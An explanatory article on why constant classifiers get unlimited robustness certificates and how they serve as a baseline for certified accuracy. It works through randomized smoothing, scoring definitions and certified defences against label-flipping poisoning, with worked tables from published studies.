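# Constant classifiers as a baseline for certified adversarial robustness

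## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and why a constant classifier always gets one

A constant classifier gives every input the same label, chosen in advance. A spam filter that marks every message "not spam" is one. In most of machine learning, it is the minimum baseline that a trained classifier should beat. Adversarial robustness is the study of whether small, deliberate changes to an input can alter a classifier's output. No change to the input can alter a constant classifier's output, so it is perfectly robust by any sound measure of stability. Its accuracy equals its class share, which is the fraction of the test set that carries the label it outputs. Some researchers plot that accuracy as a reference line when they compare certified defences, which are classifiers that come with a mathematical proof of stability.

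### Perturbations, attacks and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier mislabels it. In an image, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces demonstrations of such attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found effective ways to construct these perturbations for neural networks, and research has grown quickly since.

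Measuring robustness requires defining which changes count as small. Researchers usually pick a norm, which assigns a size to every change, and a radius r, and allow every change of size at most r. The inputs an attacker can produce this way form the perturbation ball around the original. Under the ℓ2 norm, size is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change in any one coordinate, so even a small radius lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. For strings of bits, researchers count the flipped bits (the Hamming distance). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or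 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Developers evaluate many defences only by attacking their own classifier and reporting how often the attacks fail to change its output. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set, is the most successful defence of this type. But a different attack may succeed where those failed, and NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation in the ball around a given input changes the prediction, which also rules out adversarial examples that no existing attack would find.

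Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, define a certificate for a classifier at an input x as a radius R. The certificate is sound if the classifier gives every input within distance R of x the same label that it gives x. A sound certificate is complete if no larger radius is sound. The definition does not depend on the true label of x. For a constant classifier, every radius is sound, so no finite radius is complete.

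For a two-class linear classifier that outputs the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and this distance is a sound and complete certificate. If w is zero, there is no boundary, because the classifier returns the sign of b for every input and no perturbation can change its output. Exact radii are much harder to compute for neural networks, so most methods give a radius that is sound but may be smaller than the true one.

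### Certified accuracy on ten images

The certified radius of an input is a distance within which a proof guarantees that altering the input does not change the prediction. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r.

Take a test set of ten images, six of cats and four of dogs, and an ordinary trained classifier with the following results.

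| Image | True label | Predicted label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.9 |
| 2 | cat | cat | 0.7 |
| 3 | cat | cat | 0.6 |
| 4 | cat | cat | 0.4 |
| 5 | cat | cat | 0.3 |
| 6 | cat | dog | 0.5 |
| 7 | dog | dog | 1.2 |
| 8 | dog | dog | 0.8 |
| 9 | dog | dog | 0.2 |
| 10 | dog | dog | 0.1 |

Nine of the ten predictions are right, so clean accuracy is 90%. At r = 0.25, images 9 and 10 no longer count because their radii are too small, and certified accuracy is 70%. At r = 0.5, five images remain (1, 2, 3, 7 and 8), so certified accuracy is 50%. Image 6 has a large enough radius but the wrong predicted label, so it never counts. At r = 1.0 only image 7 remains, and beyond r = 1.2 no images remain.

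The constant classifier that always answers "cat" is right on six of the ten images, and its certified radius is unlimited on all ten. Its certified accuracy is therefore 60% at every radius.

On a plot of certified accuracy against radius, the ordinary classifier's curve starts at 90% and steps down to zero. The constant classifier's curve, the constant line, is horizontal at 60%. The two curves coincide from just above r = 0.3 to r = 0.4, after which the ordinary classifier's curve falls below the constant line. Someone who compared them only at r = 0.5 would rank the constant classifier higher, 60% to 50%, even though it cannot tell a cat from a dog.

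### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

Many published curves of this kind use randomized smoothing to certify robustness. The method works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee in general use, which is for the ℓ2 norm.

The method takes a base classifier, typically a neural network, and an input x. It makes many copies of x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy. The base classifier labels the noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction for x. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the base classifier.

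Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier outputs the most likely class on a noisy copy. The certified radius is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the z for which that probability is p. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If it answers "cat" on 99% of them, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius grows to about 1.16. If the vote is evenly split, the radius is zero because Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0.

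The proof works by finding the worst case. Suppose we know only that the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of x "cat". The attacker moves x by a distance d, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the most "cat" votes are lost when the boundary between the "cat" and "not cat" regions is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move. In that arrangement the share of "cat" votes falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and any other arrangement leaves at least as many. With the numbers above, a move of 0.3 still leaves 75% of the votes. The share reaches one half at d = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

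In practice nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They then put the lower bound into the formula. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 49% of a test sample at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. A larger σ allows larger radii but reduces clean accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at 3.0.

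As p_A approaches 1, R grows without limit. Gaussian noise can land anywhere in the input space, so p_A equals 1 only if the base classifier gives the same answer almost everywhere. Under randomized smoothing, therefore, only classifiers that are constant almost everywhere have an infinite radius, and a finite number of noisy copies can certify only a finite one. The procedure takes as inputs the base classifier, the image, σ, the numbers of copies and the confidence level. It does not use the true label, which is needed only to score the result afterwards.

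### Stability and correctness

The scoring matters because a certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. In image 6 of the table, the ordinary classifier labels a cat as a dog, and a valid proof guarantees that it will keep doing so under every change of size up to 0.5. The certificate establishes that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct throughout the ball. If all the inputs in each ball share one true label, a constant classifier is stable on every input but correct throughout the ball only for inputs from the class it predicts.

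Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define "robustness" at radius r as the probability that a random input keeps its predicted label out to distance r. Their "astuteness" also requires the label to be correct, and they argue that it is the better measure for anyone who cares about both robustness and accuracy. They also point out that only a constant classifier could guarantee some minimum radius at every possible input. A classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs close enough to the boundary have arbitrarily small radii.

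Several scores in the literature mix stability and correctness differently. For the ten images at r = 0.5 they come out as follows.

| Score at r = 0.5 | Ordinary classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, right or wrong | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Stable, among the correct | 5 of 9 (56%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Correct, among the stable | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Stable and correct (certified accuracy) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

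A score that counts only stability gives the constant classifier a perfect result on any dataset. Some papers report such scores, usually under names that aren't misleading. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) reports a "certified ratio" that counts consistent predictions, and warns that "even the consistent prediction might be wrong". It also reports a separate measure of certified robustness. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), which deals with classifiers that label the nodes of a graph, uses the same term for the percentage of nodes that are certifiably robust. These ratios are reasonable for comparing two certification methods on the same classifier, since its accuracy doesn't change, but not for ranking different classifiers.

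A constant classifier also scores 100% if the number of correct, certified predictions is divided by the number of correct predictions. This problem is harder to notice because the score does take correctness into account. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) describes certified accuracy in a caption as "the percentage of correctly classified nodes that remain robust to the attack". A reader could take that to mean a share of the correctly classified nodes, but certified accuracy is usually a share of all test nodes.

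The reverse fraction, the share of stable predictions that are correct, does reveal the constant classifier's errors, but it doesn't show how few inputs a method certifies. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) found this fraction close to 100% for every method it compared on predicting angles to within 10 degrees. But at a radius of 0.15 pixels, certified accuracy over the whole test set was 95% for the new method and 39% and 2% for two others.

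*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the fraction of samples on which a classifier is ε-robust, meaning that no perturbation of size ε changes its prediction. This definition doesn't require the prediction to be correct, so a constant classifier scores 100%.

Their experiments, however, appear to count correctness as well. They compute an attack's success rate as one minus the ratio of adversarial accuracy to accuracy. Under the printed definition, an attack on a constant classifier with 60% accuracy would have a success rate of 1 − 1/0.6, or about −67%, which makes no sense as a rate. They also report 42 pairs of median scores, for up to eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets, and adversarial accuracy never exceeds accuracy, although a score for stability alone could. The error is therefore probably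 in the definition rather than the numbers. Even with the definition corrected, the success rate would be zero for every constant classifier, because its adversarial accuracy would equal its accuracy.

### What counts as a wrong answer inside the ball

Certified accuracy compares the prediction with the true label only at the centre of the ball and assumes that the same label is correct everywhere else in it. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show that this assumption cannot hold for all inputs. If every input had the same true label as all its neighbours, all inputs in a connected input space would have the same label, because a chain of neighbours links any two of them. They also set aside any notion of robustness that ignores true labels, because a constant classifier satisfies it completely with an accuracy as low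 as one divided by the number of classes. That figure holds for balanced classes, and a constant classifier that outputs a rare label is even less accurate.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, had already sorted out the competing definitions. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one. All the definitions ask how likely it is that some x′ in the ball makes the attack a success, and they differ in what they compare h(x′) with:

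- Prediction change compares it with h(x), the old prediction. A constant classifier has risk zero at every radius. The printed definition in the decision-tree study belongs here.
- Corrupted instance compares it with c(x), the true label of the original. A constant classifier's risk is one minus its class share, at every radius. Certified accuracy is a provable lower bound on one minus this risk.
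- Error region compares it with c(x′), the true label of the perturbed input. A constant classifier's risk starts at one minus its class share and rises with the radius, as more and more balls reach into another class.

Only the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions measure robust risk, the probability that some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. These two definitions agree whenever perturbations are too small to change the true label. The prediction-change definition agrees with them only if the classifier also labels every unaltered input correctly, which a constant classifier cannot do.

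The gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues calculate it for classifiers that output "true" when all the bits on a chosen list are 1, with random bit strings as inputs. Suppose the true rule checks two bits, and the classifier checks those two and eighteen others. The classifier is almost constant, since it outputs "true" for about one input in a million, and it is wrong about a quarter of the time. By their formulas, an attacker must flip ten bits on average to change its prediction, but at most three on average to reach an input that it gets wrong. The classifier looks robust when measured by prediction change because it almost always outputs "false".

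They recommend the error-region definition, as does *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019), which gives an example against the corrupted-instance definition. A parity function labels a bit string by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. A classifier that computes the function perfectly has an error-region risk of zero, but if the attacker may flip even one bit, its corrupted-instance risk is 1, the worst possible.

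Evaluators mostly use the corrupted-instance version anyway, because they can compute it from a test set, which has true labels for the test inputs but not for the altered copies around them. This does little harm at small radii. But at a radius where the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the "cat" classifier in the example still scores 60%, even though it would mislabel every picture altered that way.

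## The constant line in a study of flipped training labels

An attacker who cannot alter a classifier's inputs may be able to alter its training examples, an attack called data poisoning. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only some of the training labels. For example, if a spam filter learns from its users' reports, an attacker can report legitimate messages as spam and mark spam as harmless. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) presents a certified defence against this attack. Its plots of certified accuracy include a dotted horizontal line for the accuracy of a constant classifier.

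### What the certificate covers

The certified radius here is a number of flipped training labels. If a test input has radius r, then flipping at most r labels before training does not change the prediction for that input. Certified accuracy is defined as before. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training set, and may choose a different set of r flips for each test input.

Earlier certified defences against poisoning limited the average error over all test inputs, usually under assumptions about the data, but guaranteed nothing about any particular input. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, a plain-language account of the same work, Rosenfeld (2020) recommends a certificate for each input for sensitive decisions such as loans or parole. The applicant then knows that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with the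 training data, though the outcome may still be wrong. A lender who refuses all applicants can give every one of them this guarantee, since no change to the training labels can alter a refusal.

### A vote over noisy labels

Randomized smoothing normally adds noise to the input and takes a vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues add the noise to the training labels instead, flipping each one independently with probability q. In principle, a classifier is trained for every possible pattern of flips, and its answer on the test input is weighted by the probability of that pattern. The label with the most weight is the prediction, and p is its share of the vote. When an attacker changes r training labels, the probabilities of the noisy label sets shift, but the prediction stays the same if p is large and the shift is small.

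The size of the shift, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). An existing result on smoothing guarantees that the winning label stays the same as long as the divergence is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the number of flips that the certificate covers:

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))), rounded down.

Suppose q = 0.3 and p = 0.99. The numerator is ln(0.0396), or about −3.23, and the denominator is 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.68. The ratio is 4.76, so the certificate covers four flips. With q = 0.475 and the same p, the denominator is about −0.01 and the certificate covers 322 flips. More noise makes the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from chance, but it also makes the labels harder to learn from, so p tends to fall as q rises.

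A constant classifier predicts the same class at any noise level, so that class gets every vote and p = 1. The numerator is then the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and r has no upper limit.

For a trained classifier, a large r requires an almost unanimous vote. To cover 1,000 flips at q = 0.3, the losing label's share must be below about 10⁻²⁹⁵, which is too small to establish by sampling. Even if 100,000 classifiers trained on noisy labels all agreed, that would establish with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which covers 12 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore chose a learner whose vote they could bound by calculation.

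The learner is a linear classifier that they fit by least squares to fixed features of the inputs. The features must come from somewhere other than the labels under attack, such as a network trained on related data or a method that needs no labels. Let X hold the features of the training examples, y their labels (0 or 1) and x the features of the test input. The classifier answers 1 if α·y ≥ 1/2, where

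α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

The vector α has one entry for each training example, which is the weight of that example's label in this prediction. Because the labels enter only through the sum α·y, there is no need to retrain anything for each pattern of flips. With random flips, α·y becomes a sum of independent terms, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that such a sum lands far from its average. Writing y′ for the noisy labels,

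P(α·y′ ≤ 1/2) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) ∏ᵢ E[e^(−tαᵢy′ᵢ)].

A computer finds the best t quickly, which gives an upper limit on the vote for 0. One minus that limit is a lower limit on p, which goes into the formula for r. When the bound is too loose to determine which label has the majority, the method still makes a prediction but certifies zero flips. For more than two classes, a flipped label changes to one of the other classes at random, and the method compares the classes in pairs. The certificates hold with certainty because they do not depend on sampling.

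The constant λ controls regularization, which shrinks the weights in α. On one dataset, shrinking them raised certified accuracy at almost every number of flips but moderately lowered clean accuracy. A very large λ would turn the method into a constant classifier, because as α approaches zero, α·y stays below 1/2 for every possible set of labels and the method always predicts 0.

### Five datasets beside the line

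MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST 1/7 keeps only the ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. Rosenfeld and colleagues learned the features from the other eight digits. For comparison, they attacked an undefended neural network and counted how many label flips it took to change each prediction. The table gives their results in per cent.

| Label flips | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
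|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, under attack | 99.0 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Certified, q = 0.3 | 94.0 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 40.9 |
| Certified, q = 0.4 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| Certified, q = 0.475 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Constant line as plotted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Once 500 training labels are flipped, about 4% of the total, the undefended network does worse than a constant classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their attacks as rudimentary, so the network's true robustness may be even lower. Of the certified classifiers shown, the one with q = 0.3 is the best up to 500 flips, but it drops below the constant line before 1,500. The noisiest setting loses only nine points between one flip and 2,000, but it is never more than 23 points above the line.

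The results for the other four datasets can be read similarly. For each dataset, the next table uses the noise level with the highest certified accuracy at the largest reported number of flips. The crossing points are straight-line estimates between published figures, except for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training labels | Constant line | q | Flips at which the curve meets the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
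| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 50% | 0.475 | more than 2,000 (over 15% of labels) |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 10% | 0.05 | more than 500 (over 0.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.012 | about 427 (0.9%) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 50% | 0.0001 | about 104 (5.8%) |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50% | 0.01 | about 167 (0.7%) |

On MNIST with all ten digits, the features were simpler and certified accuracy started at only 55% to 57%. With q = 0.05, it was still 20% at 500 flips, which is twice the constant line.

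CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy on it was 50% up to 175 flips and stayed above chance up to 427. The study's text gives q = 0.12 for the 50% result, which must be a slip for 0.012. In the detailed results, certified accuracy at q = 0.1 is down to 9.8% at 300 flips, while at q = 0.012 it is still 12.0% at 400.

Dogfish is a set of dog and fish photographs from ImageNet, with 900 training images of each. Attacks with at most 23 flips changed the undefended network's prediction for more than 99% of the test images. At 23 flips, the certified classifier kept an accuracy of 81.3%, 31 points above the constant line. The undefended network's accuracy was already down to 29.3% at ten flips, far below the line.

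IMDB, a set of film reviews that the classifier must label positive or negative, gave the weakest results. Clean accuracy was about 79% at both q = 0.01 and q = 0.1, but at q = 0.01 certified accuracy was 62.8% after one flip and 53.9% after 100. The small lead over a constant classifier at 100 flips is uncertain. Every figure reported for q = 0.01 is a multiple of 1/102, which suggests that the test used 102 reviews and not all 25,000 in the test set. If so, 53.9% has a standard error of about five points, and the classifier may be no better than a constant.

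### What the line is good for

Rosenfeld and colleagues explain that a constant classifier is infinitely robust, so it can "technically" reach a certified accuracy of 50% on two classes, or 10% on ten, against any number of label flips. They call this "not a very meaningful baseline" but include the line for reference.

The constant line helps in reading the right-hand end of the curves, where a certificate covers many flips and certified accuracy is low. Without it, certified accuracy of 50% would look equally good on CIFAR-10 and Dogfish, but that is five times what a constant classifier achieves on CIFAR-10 and no more than one achieves on Dogfish without any training data. The line isn't a meaningful rival to the trained classifiers, because a classifier that cannot tell a one from a seven is useless, and beating it at one flip proves little.

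A trained classifier can still be useful even if its curve eventually crosses the line. Someone who expects an attacker to control ten labels has no reason to care about the result at 1,000. The curve is also only a lower limit on robustness, while the line is exact. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own MNIST 1/7 classifier, its accuracy under attack was up to ten points higher than its certified accuracy. They also describe a tighter way to compute r, which covers about twice as many flips for the same p but can take a lot of computation to prepare. A better proof can therefore move the crossing point to the right without changing the classifier.

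### The label must be fixed in advance

The constant classifier keeps its unlimited certificate only if its label does not depend on the training labels. A learner that predicts the most common training label for every input also produces a constant classifier, but an attacker can choose that label by flipping enough training labels.

The MNIST 1/7 training set has 6,742 ones and 6,265 sevens, so this majority learner predicts "one" for every test image. If an attacker relabels 239 of the ones as sevens, the set has 6,503 ones and 6,504 sevens, and the learner predicts "seven" instead. Its certified accuracy is therefore constant up to 238 flips and zero from 239 onwards. On Dogfish and IMDB, the two classes have equal numbers of training examples, so the majority learner needs a tie-breaking rule and a single flip can change its prediction.

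Whoever draws the line must therefore justify the choice of label without using the training labels, for example from outside knowledge of which class is more common. The choice affects the height of the line when the test classes are uneven. Ones make up 1,135 of the 2,163 test images in MNIST 1/7, so always answering "one" is right 52.5% of the time and always answering "seven" is right 47.5% of the time. The plotted 50% is the average of the two, which is what a coin toss between the labels would give. The certified classifier with q = 0.4 falls below 52.5% at about 1,800 flips, but at 2,000 flips it still scores 50.7%, just above the plotted line.

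A rule that ignores the training labels has an unlimited certificate against label flipping, even if it gives different answers to different inputs. A constant classifier is the simplest such rule. Against attacks on the input, only a constant classifier has an unlimited certificate everywhere.

### Later certified defences against poisoning

Four later studies, from 2020 to 2026, do not name a constant baseline in their main comparisons, although their results show roughly where its line would fall.

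*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the k classifiers vote. A flipped label belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. The certificate is half the vote gap between the winning class and the runner-up, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. One version of the method covers the insertion and deletion of whole training examples. The other covers only label flips, which lets all k classifiers share features learned from the unlabelled images.

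Levine and Feizi also applied an extreme version to MNIST 1/7, with a single label in each part. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, and used the labels only to decide which cluster to call "one". About 96% of the training labels are consistent with this choice, so it takes 5,953 flips to reverse it. Certified accuracy is 95.5% up to 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the training set, and then drops to zero. The constant line would be 43 points lower up to 5,952 flips and higher beyond that. If each classifier instead repeated its one label, the vote would reproduce the majority learner, and half of the gap of 477 votes would give a certificate of 238 flips.

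The certificate from such a vote cannot exceed k/2, since the gap cannot exceed k. Every curve therefore reaches zero soon after k/2 flips and crosses any constant line on the way. On CIFAR-10 with k = 1,000, certified accuracy against label flips is 50% at 392 flips and must be zero beyond 500, so it meets the 10% line between those points. On full MNIST with k = 3,000, it is 50% at 645 flips and meets the line before 1,500. The method assumes that one flip can change any classifier's vote, so it would certify only about k/2 flips even if all k classifiers ignored their labels and gave the same constant answer, which no number of flips could change.

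*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets each training example influence several of the voting classifiers, which allows a finer estimate of the harm one poisoned example can do. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, this raised certified accuracy at 50 inserted or deleted examples from 13.6% to 15.8%. This is an improvement, but both figures are only a little above the 10% that a constant classifier would certify. If certified accuracy kept falling at its current rate, both methods would reach 10% at about 60 changes.

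In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each classifier can withstand, instead of assuming that one flip changes its vote. They use extremely wide neural networks, whose behaviour matches that of a simpler model that compares the test input with each training example. In one version, with two classes and strong regularization, the prediction is a vote of all the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the test input. The best attack flips the most influential labels first, until they account for more than half of the winning margin. If all the similarities were equal, this would be the majority learner, and the result on MNIST 1/7 would again be 239 flips.

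On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues report "non-trivial" certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flips with a single network and no voting, but they do not give a baseline for "non-trivial". If they mean better than a constant classifier, certified accuracy is still above 10% at 1,000 flips, more than twice the number at which it falls to 10% in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study. If they only mean above zero, it could fall to 10% before 1,000 flips.

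Their summary score has a related problem. They define median certified robustness as the number of flips up to which the predictions for half of the *correctly classified* inputs stay the same. As with other scores that measure stability only among correct predictions, a constant classifier gets a perfect result, in this case an unlimited score, even with an accuracy of 10%. Levine and Feizi use the same name for the attack size at which certified accuracy over the whole test set is 50%. By that definition, a constant classifier on CIFAR-10 has no score because it never reaches 50%, but on two balanced classes its score is still unlimited because the constant line is at exactly 50%.

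The missing constant line matters most in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It studies classifiers that learn a new task from ten examples of each of five classes, while an attacker may replace some of those 50 examples. Each test uses equal numbers of inputs from the five classes, so a constant classifier scores exactly 20%. The table shows certified accuracy on CiteSeer, where classifiers assign scientific publications to topics. LeFCert is the paper's new method, and the other three are earlier ones.

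| Poisoned examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 59% | 49% | 29% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 65% | 52% | 35% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| FCert | 53% | 47% | 34% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 65% | 62% | 57% | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Constant classifier | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Lai and colleagues report that with three poisoned examples, LeFCert outperforms the three earlier methods by 157%, 206% and 444%. But all three are below 20% at that point, so the constant classifier is the strongest available comparison. LeFCert's 49% is about two and a half times the constant classifier's score, which is still a clear success. With five poisoned examples, all four methods certify nothing on every dataset Lai and colleagues tested, and a constant classifier beats them all.

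Whether a curve lies above the line can also depend on whether the attacker can choose a separate attack for each test input or must use one attack for all of them. Most of these studies allow separate attacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can change either of two predictions but not both at once. Certified accuracy is then zero under separate attacks, but any single shared attack leaves one of the two predictions unchanged. A constant classifier scores the same either way. In a second experiment on CiteSeer, with more test inputs, Lai and colleagues computed both versions for LeFCert with four poisoned examples. It scored 15% against separate attacks, below the 20% line, and 31% against one shared attack, above it.

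Their setting also has a stronger baseline than a constant classifier. They build on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can label an image by comparing it with the names of the five classes, without using any of the 50 examples. An attacker who can change only those examples cannot affect its answers, so its certified accuracy would also be a horizontal line, at its clean accuracy. Lai and colleagues describe this method but do not include it in their comparison of certified defences. The line is likely to be well above 20% if the model already recognizes the classes by name, and a certified defence trained on the examples would need to beat it.

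## Computing the constant classifier's curve and comparing published defences with it

Most published curves for attacks on the input, unlike those for label flipping, come from randomized smoothing with sampling, which can certify only a finite radius, even for a constant classifier. The constant classifier's curve is horizontal up to that radius and zero beyond it. The radius depends on the noise level σ and on the certification budget N, the number of noisy copies per input.

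### What different certificates report

A method that checks exactly whether a given radius is sound would accept every radius for a constant classifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a method could find a radius by binary search if the input space is bounded. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so no two images are more than √3,072 ≈ 55.4 apart under the ℓ2 norm. For a constant classifier, the search would end at 55.4, which covers every possible image.

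A Lipschitz certificate uses the scores behind the label. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. Its Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change: moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most Ld. Under the ℓ2 norm, the certificate is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The margin is the gap between the two scores, and it indicates little about robustness without the Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image. For the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

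If a constant classifier gives every input the same scores, L is zero, and the certificate is a positive margin divided by zero, which counts as infinite. A program may still report a finite number, because many certified networks consist of layers that cannot stretch distances, and for these it uses L = 1 without measuring it. A constant classifier that scores "cat" at B and every other class at 0 then gets a radius of B/√2. B can be any size, because the constraint on the layers does not cover the bias, a fixed number that a layer adds to each score. *LipNeXt* (2026) tests networks of this type on ImageNet at radii of 36/255 and 1. A constant classifier would need biases of only 0.2 and 1.42 to be certified at these radii.

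Other programs test a fixed list of radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses CROWN-IBP, a method that computes a lower bound on how far the true class's score stays above each other class's score throughout an ℓ∞ ball. The program tries radii up to 16/255 and reports the largest one that passes. A constant classifier would get 16/255 for every input of the class it predicts and no certificate for any other input, because the test uses the true label.

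### The radius from a unanimous vote

In randomized smoothing, every noisy copy gets the same label from a constant classifier, so the vote is N out of N. If the true probability of that label were p, a unanimous vote would happen with probability p^N. The procedure accepts an error probability of α, usually 0.001, and rules out every p that would make the observed vote less likely than α. The smallest p that remains satisfies p^N = α, so the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/N). Putting this bound into the radius formula gives

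R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

Cohen and colleagues derive this formula for the most favourable case, a base classifier that assigns the same label to every input. For α = 0.001, it gives the following radii.

| N | Lower bound on p_A | Radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.999309 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
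| 100,000 | 0.9999309 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999309 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 |

No classifier can get a larger radius from the same σ, N and α, because all N of the constant classifier's votes already agree on every input. The table therefore also gives the limit for trained classifiers, which reach it only on inputs where all N votes agree.

The limit grows slowly with the number of copies. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds 0.96σ, but going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 adds only 0.54σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, but the formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million. With 100,000 copies, raising the error probability α from 0.001 to 0.01 only moves the limit from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. Nine copies are too few to certify anything at α = 0.001, because even a unanimous vote leaves the lower bound on p_A below one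 half.

Large budgets require a lot of compute when the classifier is a neural network. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with 100,000 copies of each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The constant classifier's curve requires no GPU time because the result of every vote is known in advance.

### Why noise is free for a constant classifier

The certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ. Noise cannot change a constant classifier's answer, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at every σ. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the radius is 3.81 at σ = 1. At σ = 14.6 it is 55.6, more than the distance between any two images. At σ = 37, 100 copies would be enough for the radius to exceed that distance.

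A trained classifier has to classify images despite the added noise. With the simplest training method, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 81.3% at σ = 0.25 to 51.5% at σ = 1 (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*).

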